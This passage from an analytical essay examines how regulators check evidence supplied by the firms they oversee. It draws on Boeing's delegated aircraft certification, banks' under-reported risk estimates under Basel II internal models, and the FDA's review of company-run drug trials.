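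The law also created an expert panel to examine safety at Boeing and other manufacturers. By February 2024 the FAA panel had reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It found a disconnect on safety between Boeing's senior managers and other employees, and said that staff, including ODA unit members, questioned whether they could report problems without retaliation. The ban on undue pressure had been in force for three years by then. The FAA had fined Boeing in February 2021, partly over pressure on unit members, but Boeing settled that case and one other for a combined total of about $1.2 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

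The criminal case involved much larger sums. Under the 2021 agreement, the government postponed the prosecution for three years, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual charged. In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, and Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, rejected the plea deal in December 2024.

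The Justice Department changed course in May 2025 and agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including further compensation for the victims' families. O'Connor dismissed the case that November at the government's request, although he criticised the agreement for failing to secure accountability. Many of the families had wanted a trial. Boeing therefore paid heavily for deceiving its regulator but was not convicted. The payments give other manufacturers and developers a financial reason to be careful, but the case gives executives little reason to fear personal punishment.

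### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, leaving a hole in the side of the aircraft. Nobody died. DOT OIG (2024), a report by the transport department's inspector general, noted that Boeing had delivered the aircraft only two months earlier. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair rivets and had not replaced the four bolts that held it in place. The aircraft therefore did not match its design, which was sound.

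This was a production failure, and the FAA had already taken back some of the production checks. In November 2019 it stopped Boeing's ODA unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for Boeing's 787 after finding manufacturing defects. The FAA itself had therefore issued the certificate for the Alaska Airlines aircraft. Its inspectors could not easily have seen the missing bolts, because an interior panel covered the plug by the time the aircraft was finished. A government inspector who examines only the finished product can miss the same defect as a company inspector.

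The inspector general concluded in October 2024 that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective. By then the FAA had limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors into the factories. Sending inspectors into the factories was more useful than checking more finished aircraft, because inspectors there can see whether workers record removing a part and put it back.

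### Why the FAA gave authority back

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. Boeing's unit could keep making delegated findings, but the FAA still issued all the airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft. In late September 2025 it began returning that task to Boeing. Boeing's unit and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks, so the agency could compare their work on similar aircraft from the same factories. The FAA said the change would also free its inspectors to watch production more closely. In July 2026 the FAA returned the authority to Boeing.

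The comparison was a sensible way to test part of a delegated system. Suppose FAA inspectors found an average of ten defects per aircraft in the weeks they did the inspections, and Boeing's unit found four in its weeks. Unless the quality of the factory's work happened to vary with the inspection schedule, the difference would suggest that Boeing's inspectors were missing defects or letting them pass. If both found about ten, the FAA would have some evidence that delegating the task did not lower the standard. A regulator that only audits a company's paperwork does not have this benchmark.

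The test has weaknesses even for production. Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was watching, so they may have been more careful than they will be in 2028. A defect that neither group can see, like the missing bolts, does not affect the comparison. Similar results would show only that the two groups were about equally good, not that either was good enough.

The comparison also gives almost no evidence about design. An inspector who issues an airworthiness certificate checks whether the aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. MCAS was part of the MAX's approved design, so an aircraft with the dangerous software installed correctly would have passed whether the FAA or Boeing was issuing certificates that week. Only the faulty sensor-disagreement alert departed from the approved design, and Boeing delivered about 200 aircraft with that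 defect before the first crash.

Testing delegated design work in the same way would be much harder. The FAA would have to give its own engineers and the members of Boeing's unit the same safety assessment, keep them from seeing each other's conclusions, and then compare the problems they found. It could use old assessments with known flaws, including the one for MCAS, provided that the engineers did not recognise them. A new airliner design appears only every few years, and its worst flaw may not be found until it is in service. Finished aircraft leave Boeing's factories every week, so the FAA could gather evidence on its inspectors within months.

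## Do firms bend the numbers when their own models set the requirement? Basel II

Bank supervisors can check firms' estimates more easily than the FAA can, because some borrowers default every year, while a flaw in an aircraft design may stay hidden until a crash. Anyone with access to the records can compare a bank's estimates with what happened. Economists have done this for thousands of companies that borrowed from several banks at once, and found that banks tended to report lower risks when doing so reduced the capital they had to hold.

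### What one estimate is worth

Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a company, using €8 million of its owners' money, called capital, and €92 million borrowed from depositors and others. If the company fails and the bank recovers only €90 million, the capital is gone and the bank owes €2 million more than it has. Owners still prefer to use little capital, because they then earn the same profit on a smaller investment.

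Basel II's formula calculates the minimum from four main numbers. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) defines them as follows:

- The default probability is the bank's estimate of the chance that the borrower defaults within a year.
- The loss given default is the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default. Banks on the simpler "foundation" version use a fixed figure, 45% for an ordinary unsecured company loan. Banks on the "advanced" version estimate it themselves.
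- The correlation measures how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy. The committee sets it with an equation, at between 12% for the riskiest large companies and 24% for the safest.
- The confidence level is 99.9%, so a bank's losses should exceed its capital only once in a thousand years on average.

If p is the default probability, L the loss given default and R the correlation, the required capital per euro lent is:

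K = [L × N( (G(p) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − p × L] × m

N is the function that gives probabilities under the normal, bell-shaped curve, and G is its inverse. The N(…) term converts the default probability in an average year into the probability in a once-in-a-thousand-years bad year. Multiplying by L gives the loss in that year. The formula then subtracts p × L, the loss in an average year, because the bank should already cover that from its income and provisions. The factor m increases the result for loans that run longer than a year.

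The table shows the calculation for a €100 million loan with two and a half years left to run. The risk weights match those in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019).

| Step | Bank enters 1% | Bank enters 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability in a one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year, at 45% per default | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Loss in an average year, which the formula subtracts | 0.45% | 0.23% |
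| Remaining unexpected loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Factor for the length of the loan | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Required capital, as a share of the loan | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight (required capital divided by 8%) | 92.32% | 69.61% |
| Required capital | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |

Entering a default probability of 0.5% instead of 1% cuts the capital the bank needs by €1.82 million, about a quarter. If the loan earns €1 million a year after costs, the owners' return rises from 13.5% to 18%. If the true probability is 1%, depositors are less safe than the rules intend. Leaving aside the factor for the length of the loan, a bank with many such loans would run out of capital and provisions about once in 250 years instead of once in 1,000.

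Small changes in the estimated probability of default affect the capital requirement most for safe borrowers. For a riskier borrower, cutting the estimate from 6% to 5% lowers the requirement by only 6%. The estimated loss given default matters even more, because the requirement is proportional to it, so a bank on the advanced version that halves this estimate also halves its requirement.

The committee chose such a high confidence level partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates. This margin helps if the errors are random, since a bank with many loans will overestimate some risks and underestimate others, but it helps much less if the errors all lower the capital requirement.

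### German loans under two sets of rules

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Of 1,603 German banks in the central bank's loan register, 45 large ones chose to use internal models. Supervisors approved these models one portfolio at a time, over several years. In the meantime, each bank's estimates of default probability set the capital requirement for some of its loans, while for others the bank reported an estimate but held a standard amount of capital.

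Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap as a natural experiment. A toolmaker, for example, might borrow from two of the 45 banks, one that has already moved the loan to its approved model and one that is still waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the toolmaker defaults within a year, which does not depend on the terms of either loan. Between 2008 and 2012, the estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that were not, for the same company in the same year. For a typical borrower, correcting the gap would raise the capital requirement from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09 per €100 of unsecured lending.

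The estimates used to set capital requirements were also below actual default rates in every year of the study. The same banks' estimates for their other loans roughly matched defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards. This is evidence against blaming the gap on Germany's 2009 recession, which could have pushed defaults above the average over good and bad years that the formula requires.

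Banks understated the risk most where they gained most from doing so. Behn and colleagues split the loans rated with approved models into four groups by reported default probability. In the safest group, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. In the riskiest group, defaults were only 1.2 times as common as banks had reported. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same company in the same year.

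Banks seem to have known about at least some of this risk. They charged higher interest on loans in approved portfolios than on their other loans, even to the same company in the same year. However, the researchers had to work out interest rates from repayment records, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. This figure is rougher than the comparison between banks because most of it comes from the loans rated safest, and sorting loans by the banks' own estimates exaggerates the error there. Even if a bank's mistakes were random, many of its lowest estimates would be too low by chance. But random mistakes alone would also have made banks overestimate defaults in the riskiest group, and banks underestimated defaults in all four groups.

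In the 2016 version of their paper, Behn and colleagues reported that internal estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates, and that loans made under the new approach had higher losses. In the 2021 version, revised after comments from the editor and referees of the *Journal of Finance*, they stated more directly that banks "systematically underreported risk", but their evidence on losses was more qualified. The first write-offs on individual loans were similar in the two groups, and a clear gap appeared only after banks made later adjustments to whole portfolios. They published the final article in that journal in 2022.

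As the researchers say, none of this is evidence of fraud. They found no sign that banks lowered their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, a change supervisors would have noticed. The errors were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before it. A loan officer who doubts a new customer's managers can leave those doubts out of the rating, and no outsider can prove that the officer had them.

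Banks could also underestimate risk without anyone deliberately lowering the numbers. When several banks estimate a company's risk, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan, so that bank will tend to hold loans whose risk its model underestimates. This does not easily explain the higher interest rates, and the bank would be short of capital whether or not the underestimate was deliberate.

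Supervisors had approved all the models. Those models ranked borrowers from safe to risky slightly better than the others did, but they understated the level of risk. Supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time, each with few defaults to judge it by, and they did not see the interest rates. The economists could pool the records of 45 banks over five years, and supervisors could have found the pattern too if they had pooled the same data.

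### Weak banks and trading desks

Banks outside Germany showed a similar pattern. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) covers 115 banks in 21 rich countries from 2004 to 2010. After a supervisor approved a bank's internal models, the bank's ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points. For the average bank, this raised the reported capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points without any new capital.

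The rules were partly designed to produce such a fall, so it does not prove manipulation. When the Basel Committee published the accord in 2004, it said it wanted to keep total capital broadly level while giving banks an incentive to adopt the more advanced approaches. Differences between banks are better evidence of manipulation. The fall was larger at banks with little capital, and in countries where one supervisor oversaw many banks with approved models or had weak legal powers. Among banks that later failed, reported risk rose before failure only at those that had not yet adopted internal models. At weak banks with approved models it tended to fall, although too few banks failed for this last result to be reliable.

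Banks in the United States often share large loans. In "Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models" (2014), Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same shared loan. Banks with lower capital ratios reported lower risks. Averaged over a whole portfolio, banks' estimates of the default probability could differ by as much as one percentage point. The banks were still calculating Basel II requirements in trial runs, so lower estimates did not yet reduce their actual requirements, but the banks had good reason to expect that they soon would.

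Supervisors can check models of trading risk much more quickly, through backtesting. Each trading day, a bank estimates a loss that it should exceed on only one day in a hundred, a measure known as value at risk. The supervisor then counts how often the bank's losses exceeded the estimate over the past 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three of these exceptions, and up to four bring no penalty. At five, the supervisor raises the multiplier that converts the estimate into required capital from 3 to 3.4. The multiplier rises with further exceptions until it reaches 4 at ten, when the supervisor can also withdraw approval of the model.

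Even with 250 observations a year, this test is weak. If losses exceed a model's estimate twice as often as they should, the model still has about a 44% chance of producing four exceptions or fewer. The penalty is also small. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is €100 million but it reports €80 million. If its daily results follow a bell-shaped curve, it should have about eight exceptions a year, which raises the multiplier from 3 to 3.75. Its requirement is then 3.75 × €80 million = €300 million, the same as if it had reported €100 million with a multiplier of 3. The penalty only cancels the gain, and the bank holds too little capital while the exceptions build up.

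Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng used these exceptions to test whether banks understated their risk in "The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk" (2017). They found that when a large bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported risk more often in the following quarter. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading operations and during financial crises. It also varied with the steps in the penalty, as we would expect if banks weighed the capital they could save against the chance of a higher multiplier. The general loss of model accuracy in a crisis would not by itself explain why banks that had just lost capital had more exceptions.

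Risk in one department can also lead a bank to shade its numbers in another. Abbassi and Schmidt (2018), in *A comprehensive view on risk reporting*, found that German banks reported lower risks on their loans when they faced higher risks in their trading. The effect was strongest at the banks with the least capital and appeared only at banks on the advanced version, which leaves more to the bank's judgment. Abbassi and Schmidt regard this as within the discretion that regulators allow and do not call it abuse. That is a fair description of the law, but a supervisor who checks each model against the rules may therefore find nothing wrong while the bank's total capital is too low.

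### The banks' reply

Banks have honest reasons to estimate different risks for the same borrower. One bank may estimate the average risk over a whole business cycle and another the risk in the coming year, and both methods were acceptable. National supervisors have also applied different definitions of default. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), the trade body for large banks active in European markets, has defended internal models on such grounds. It argues that regulators should make the models more consistent and keep the link between capital and risk.

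The Basel Committee's own research partly supported the banks. Its July 2013 study of more than 100 large banks found that up to three quarters of the variation in their average risk weights came from real differences in the riskiness of their assets. The rest came from differences in the practices of banks and supervisors. The committee also asked 32 banks to rate the same borrowers. They mostly agreed about which borrowers were riskier but not about how risky they were. Replacing a bank's estimates with the average would have changed a capital ratio of 10% by less than one percentage point for most of the banks, and by as much as two points, up or down, for a few.

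Mariathasan and Merrouche report that in the same year the European Banking Authority compared 89 banks and found that almost 30% of the variation could not be explained by fundamentals. The two estimates are close, and both suggest that models measure something real.

These studies do not answer the evidence from Germany, because they measure how much banks differ from each other, not whether banks understate risk. Suppose two banks should have average risk weights of 40% and 80%, but each understates its risk by a quarter, so they report 30% and 60%. The difference between them reflects real risk, so a study of variation would find nothing wrong, but both banks have a quarter less capital than they should. Comparing banks with each other can identify an outlier, but showing that all of them are too optimistic requires a comparison with actual defaults. A bank also has a reason to be careful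 in rating a test portfolio if it knows its supervisor will compare its ratings with those of other banks.

The industry is right that variation in banks' numbers is, on its own, weak evidence that banks shade them. Its better argument is that flat requirements also distort lending, as the 1988 accord did, and the research on shading does not show that returning to flat requirements would be safer.

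### Northern Rock and JPMorgan

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank that had grown quickly by borrowing from financial markets. On 29 June 2007 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's bank supervisor, allowed it to use its own models. Mortgage lenders had a lot to gain from this. Under the 1988 accord, a typical mortgage had a risk weight of 50%. The committee's table gives about 19% for a mortgage with a default probability of 0.5% and a loss given default of 25%, which cuts the minimum capital from £4 to about £1.56 for every £100 lent.

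On 25 July, Northern Rock told investors that it expected to have surplus capital over the following years, and raised its interim dividend by 30%. In August the markets it borrowed from stopped lending. On 14 September, 11 weeks after the approval, depositors began queuing outside its branches to withdraw their money. The bank cancelled the dividend before paying it, and the government nationalised it in February 2008.

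The run on Northern Rock came from its reliance on short-term lenders who could leave, a danger that the formula does not measure, rather than from its models. The approval had not reduced the bank's capital either, because the bank never paid the larger dividend. But its assets in June 2007 were nearly 60 times its common equity, and a supervisor that looked at this ratio would have had little reason to let it return money to shareholders. A parliamentary committee criticised the supervisor for letting the bank weaken its balance sheet when the supervisor was already worried about liquidity. The supervisor's own auditors also found serious failings in its oversight of the bank.

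The data behind the bank's figures were unreliable as well. In 2010 the Financial Services Authority fined two former Northern Rock executives for misreporting mortgage arrears. Staff had left out about 1,900 loans. According to the regulator, including them would have raised the share of mortgages in arrears at the start of 2007 from 0.42% to 0.68%. Comparing a bank's estimates with outcomes works only if the bank reports the outcomes honestly.

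In January 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the American bank's spare deposits, held a large and growing position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. For several days its value at risk, a measure of trading risk, exceeded the bank's limit. At the end of the month the bank introduced a new model, which roughly halved the figure and ended the breach. Traders then increased the position.

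JPMorgan reported an average value at risk of $67 million for the office in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model, which gave $129 million for the same quarter. It lost at least $6.2 billion on the position. The bank's internal investigation found that staff had run the new model on spreadsheets, copying data by hand from one to another. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model under pressure to finish quickly. Senate investigators found that the bank had told its federal supervisor the new model would sharply reduce the reported risk, and that the supervisor did not ask why.

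This case weakens the argument that a bank will not want to mislead itself if it has to use its estimates in its own management. At JPMorgan, the new model mattered most for the bank's own limits, and the traders gained from a risk estimate that was too low. The bank as a whole lost from it but did not choose the model. The spreadsheet error may have been honest, but staff have less reason to look for mistakes in a model that gives the answer they want.

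### Did Basel II cause the 2008 crisis?

Basel II is unlikely to have caused the financial crisis, although some critics blame it. Most of the bad American mortgages were made from 2004 to 2006, before the rules took effect in the United States.

| Jurisdiction | When Basel II took effect |
|---|---|
| European Union, including the UK | January 2007, but banks could keep the old rules until January 2008; the advanced version for company loans began in 2008 |
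| Japan | End of March 2007 |
| Switzerland | January 2007; the advanced version began in January 2008 |
| Canada | November 2007 |
| Australia | January 2008 |
| United States | April 2008, for the largest banks only; the first of them began to use their models for actual requirements in 2014 |

Where the new rules did apply, temporary floors limited their effect. According to the BIS, banks using the new approaches had to hold at least 90% of the capital required by the 1988 accord for the year starting at the end of 2007, and at least 80% for the year after. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, internal models could therefore have cut a bank's minimum requirement by at most 10%.

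Critics have a stronger case against using banks' own models than against Basel II itself. The 1996 rules on trading risk were in force in the United States and Europe for a decade before the crisis, and some banks kept mortgage securities in their trading books, where value at risk required very little capital for them. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission also let the five largest American investment banks calculate capital with their own models, under rules close to Basel II. One of them, Bear Stearns, was still reporting more capital than it was required to hold when it collapsed in March 2008.

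Basel II also made the downturn harder for some borrowers. Behn and colleagues note that after Lehman's collapse, German banks raised their estimates of default probabilities, which increased their capital requirements, and banks with internal models cut lending more than the others. A requirement that follows risk will rise in a recession, when banks are least able to meet it. This is a fault in the formula that honest estimates would not remove.

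### The retreat from internal models

After the crisis, regulators kept internal models but limited how much a bank could gain from them, beginning with the leverage ratio in Basel III, the 2010 accord. A bank must hold Tier 1 capital, its best-quality capital, equal to at least 3% of its total exposures, whatever their risk. The risk-based minimum for Tier 1 is 6% of risk-weighted assets, so before any extra buffers, the leverage ratio is the tighter rule when a bank's average risk weight is below 50%. Once the average is that low, reducing risk estimates further does not reduce the capital the bank must hold.

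In December 2017 the Basel Committee added an output floor, which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure given by the regulator's standard weights. The standard weight for a company without a credit rating is usually 100%. Suppose a bank made only loans like the €100 million one above. If it entered a default probability of 1%, the weight would be about 92% and the floor would have no effect. At 0.5%, the floor would raise the weight from about 70% to 72.5%. At 0.1%, it would raise the weight from about 30% to 72.5%, and the capital required for the loan from €2.4 million to €5.8 million.

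The floor limits large understatements more than small ones. In the example, it cancels only about €230,000 of the €1.82 million the bank saved by entering 0.5%. Once the floor applies, a bank needs the same capital for a strong unrated company as for a weak one, which brings back part of the problem Basel II was meant to solve.

The committee also restricted the models. Banks may no longer estimate the loss given default for loans to other banks or to companies with more than €500 million in annual revenue. They may not use internal models at all for most holdings of shares or for operational risk, such as losses from fraud. The committee raised the lowest default probability a bank can enter for a company from 0.03% to 0.05%, which would increase the capital for the safest loans by more than a third under the 2004 formula. For trading risk, banks must now get approval for each trading desk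 separately, and a desk whose model fails its tests can no longer use it.

These limits address the weaknesses the research found. Large companies rarely default, so banks have little data for estimating their losses on them, and supervisors have little data for checking the estimates. The committee kept models where banks have more records, such as household loans. According to BIS, banks with supervisory approval can still rely on their own estimates, and the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* still uses the same kind of formulas to convert them into risk weights.

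National governments have moved more slowly. The European Union began to phase in the floor in January 2025, at 50%. It rose to 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030. But until the end of 2032, EU law lets a bank calculate the floor using a weight of 65% instead of 100% for an unrated company if the bank itself estimates the company's default probability at 0.5% or less. In the example, the bank that enters 0.5% would then face a floor of 72.5% × 65%, or about 47%, which is well below its modelled weight and has no effect. The floor therefore depends partly on the bank's own estimate, which it was supposed to guard against. Lawmakers allowed this because few European companies have credit ratings and a weight of 100% is too high for many of them. The EU has also postponed the new trading rules to 2027 at the earliest.

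The UK postponed its version of the reforms three times. They are due to start in January 2027, with the full floor in 2030. Separately, the European Central Bank sent inspectors to re-examine the models of the large banks it supervises.

The United States has relied less on banks' models since the crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to meet the standard requirement as well as the modelled one, so the floor is in effect 100% of the American standard approach. In July 2023 regulators proposed to stop using banks' own credit models for capital requirements, as part of a package that would have raised requirements considerably. Banks campaigned against it, regulators abandoned that version, and work on a lighter replacement continued into 2026. In November 2025 regulators also loosened the stricter leverage ratio for the largest American banks, arguing that it discouraged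 them from holding and trading government bonds.

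## Can private evidence be trusted if a public body sets the test and rechecks the data? Drug approval

Bank supervisors approve a bank's model and then receive its results. The FDA requires much more of drug companies. Before the main trials begin, a company must tell the agency how it will test the drug. Afterwards it must hand over the records of individual patients, and FDA staff redo the calculations. But the company still runs the trials and pays for them, and a favourable result can be worth billions of dollars.

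### From the first human test to a decision

Before a US trial in humans, the sponsor sends the FDA an application that includes the protocol, the detailed plan of the trial. The trial may start 30 days later unless the FDA has put it on hold, according to *The Food and Drug Administration’s Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog. An ethics committee must also approve the trial. A sponsor could present its animal studies too favourably in the application, or avoid the application by running its trials entirely abroad. The FDA still accepts foreign results if the research followed its rules on good clinical practice, as GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) explains.

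The sponsor and the FDA then discuss the design of the main trials. The most important choice is the primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeded, such as the change in patients' depression scores after eight weeks. The sponsor proposes the endpoint, and the FDA can refuse to accept it as a basis for approval.

The timing of this agreement matters because a sponsor that chose its endpoint after seeing the results could usually find one that made its drug look effective. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to beat a placebo on any one outcome. If the sponsor measured ten unrelated outcomes and reported the best, the chance would rise to about 22%. Fixing one endpoint in advance keeps it at 1 in 40. Since the 1960s the FDA has usually asked for two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both by luck only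 about once in 1,600 attempts.

Even with an agreed endpoint, the sponsor has a lot of influence over the trial's design. It proposes the dose, the kind of patients and the length of the trial. A short trial in fairly healthy people may miss a harm that develops slowly in sicker patients.

The sponsor also controls the trials. It selects the doctors who treat the patients, and it may pass its duties to a contract research organisation, a company that runs trials for others. In most main trials, patients are randomly assigned the drug or the comparison treatment, and neither they nor their doctors know which, so deliberately favouring the drug is hard. But a doctor can enrol patients who do not qualify, invent records or leave out side effects. The sponsor must monitor the doctors, but it may not look hard for problems that would delay its application.

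When the trials are finished, the sponsor submits the results to the FDA, including data on individual patients. It must include trials that failed, but it could still classify events in a way that favors its drug, for example by recording a possible heart attack as chest pain.

FDA doctors and statisticians then re-analyze the data. They typically work from scratch so that the sponsor's presentation does not sway them, as Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, says in The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*. They can check whether the result depends on one hospital or on how the sponsor handled data from patients who dropped out, but they cannot easily detect a false entry that fits the rest of the data. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has traditionally relied on sponsors' own analyses.

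The FDA may also inspect some of the trial sites. It sometimes asks outside advisers to vote on the drug, but their votes do not bind it. It then either approves the drug or writes to the sponsor explaining what is missing. The sponsor has no say in this decision, although it can lobby officials and fund patient groups that plead for approval. The agency aims to finish within ten months of accepting an application for a new drug, or six if the drug is a priority. It negotiates these targets with the companies whose fees pay for part of the work.

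### How many sites the FDA inspects

The HHS inspector general estimated that the FDA inspected just under 1% of clinical trial sites in fiscal years 2000 to 2005. The inspector general's staff counted 2,855 site inspections but had to estimate the number of sites, because the FDA had no list of them all. They took a random sample of trials from a public registry, found an average of 23 sites per trial, and multiplied this by the 15,268 applications to begin human testing that the FDA had received. This gave about 350,000 sites. Allowing for sampling error, the share inspected was at most slightly above 1%.

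Later figures are similar, although nobody seems to have repeated the calculation. The trade magazine *Applied Clinical Trials* has put inspections at "only one percent of investigators listed in new drug applications".

A 2010 follow-up report by the inspector general found that the FDA had inspected under 1% of foreign sites, according to Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites*. Important trials can get more attention. Before the FDA licensed Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, its inspectors visited nine of the 153 trial sites, or 6%, according to an investigation by the medical journal *The BMJ* reported in SciTechDaily (2023).

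The number of drug-related inspections of clinical research has also fallen, from 976 in fiscal 2017 to 537 in 2022, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. FDA officials blamed the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. Government Executive's *FDA clinical inspections are plummeting due to staffing issues* (2024) reported the auditors' warning that the decline was leading to less informed drug approvals. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 609 completed inspections of the doctors who run trials, across drugs, vaccines, medical devices and veterinary products. If as many sites joined trials each year as in the early 2000s, that would again be about 1% of sites.

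A low inspection rate matters less if the FDA chooses sites well. It ranks the doctors in each application by 23 signs of risk, including how many patients they enrolled, how well the drug did at their site, and any complaints. If five of a trial's 150 sites invented data, inspectors visiting nine sites at random would have about a 27% chance of visiting at least one of the five. Ranking by risk should raise that chance considerably if dishonest sites report unusual results. If the sites were of equal size, the invented data would cover only about 3% of the patients, which is rarely enough to make a useless drug look good.

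It is harder to judge the quality of trials from the inspections. In fiscal 2024, the FDA concluded that 15 of the 609 inspections, or 2.5%, called for official action. The share was only 0.3% among 2,386 routine inspections for drug applications from 2017 to 2023 (Hayes, 2025, *7-year FDA review finds improved GCP compliance*). This may mean that trial sites mostly follow the rules. But GAO interviewed 15 of about 100 inspectors, and they were frustrated that the problems they reported did not lead to more serious classifications. Reviewers at the FDA's drug centre, which is separate from the inspectors' office, make the final classification. GAO did not establish whether the inspectors or the reviewers were right.

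Most inspections also happen too late to protect the patients in the trial. The HHS inspector general found that inspectors usually checked data two to three years after the trials ended. When they found serious violations, the FDA sent a warning letter in 70% of cases and threw out the data in 1%.

### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

Inspections are only one of the FDA's checks. Its own files proved more useful when Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues compared them with medical journals in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They obtained the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for the same trials in journals.

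In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% successful (Medical Xpress, 2008). Companies had left most of the failed trials unpublished, or published them in a way that made them look successful.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The effect size in the table is the average advantage of the drug over the placebo, measured in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

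| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that the FDA judged successful | 38 | 15 |
| Of these, published as successful | 37 | 15 |
| Trials that the FDA did not judge successful | 36 | 15 |
| Of these, published as unsuccessful | 3 | 7 |
| Of these, published as if successful | 11 | 2 |
| Of these, unpublished | 22 | 6 |
| Effect size in FDA reviews | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

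The FDA's files were more accurate than journal articles partly because the agency received each protocol before the trial began, so a company could not hide a trial or switch its endpoint unnoticed. The agency also required the results of every relevant trial before approving a drug. Journals received only the articles that companies chose to send, and their editors may have preferred positive ones.

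Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, for example, both failed on the endpoint in their protocols. The sponsor published them only as a combined analysis, which used a different method than planned to account for patients who had dropped out, and the combined result was statistically significant. Doctors who read the article would have seen a success, while FDA reviewers, who had the original plan, could see two failures. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the planned method, the drug's advantage was not statistically significant.

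Reporting was better in the newer group, where companies had honestly published 47% of unsuccessful trials, compared with 11% in the older group by the update's slightly different count. Turner and colleagues think new rules probably played a major part, including a 2007 law that required companies to register trials and post results publicly. They also note that the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines under that law uncollected. The sample is small, and when they counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration in the newer group disappeared.

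These findings support the FDA's access to evidence more strongly than its approval standard. The agency mainly asks whether a sponsor has enough successful trials, and a company can keep running trials until it does. The FDA's files on the antidepressant vilazodone contain five failed trials and two successful ones. If a drug did nothing, the chance of at least two successes in seven trials would be about 1.2%, roughly 20 times the chance of two successes in two trials. Vilazodone probably has some effect, since three of the failed trials tested no more than half the dose used in the successful ones. But the agency could weigh the failures only because it had them on file.

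### What company sponsorship changes

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded trials with trials that had other funding. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would be. The sponsored studies' written conclusions were also more often favourable, and matched their own results less well.

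Poor methods do not seem to explain the difference. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), a journal version of the review, found that sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients at random and keeping track of them, and better at concealing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks had missed some bias.

Part of the explanation may be innocent, because a company tends to pay for large trials of drugs it already has reason to think will work. But a company can also get the answer it wants from a well-run trial by choosing the question carefully. In a 2006 paper in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-sponsored trials, so different companies' trials contradicted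 each other about which drug was better. A sponsor can favor its own drug by giving patients too little of the competing drug, or so much that it causes side effects.

The Cochrane review mostly covers published studies, so its figures are affected by the selective publication that Turner found. The FDA also sees the unpublished trials, and for approval it usually asks whether a drug beats a placebo, a test that is harder to rig than a comparison with a rival drug. The review is therefore a better guide to what happens without the FDA's checks than to how often the agency makes mistakes.

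### Vioxx

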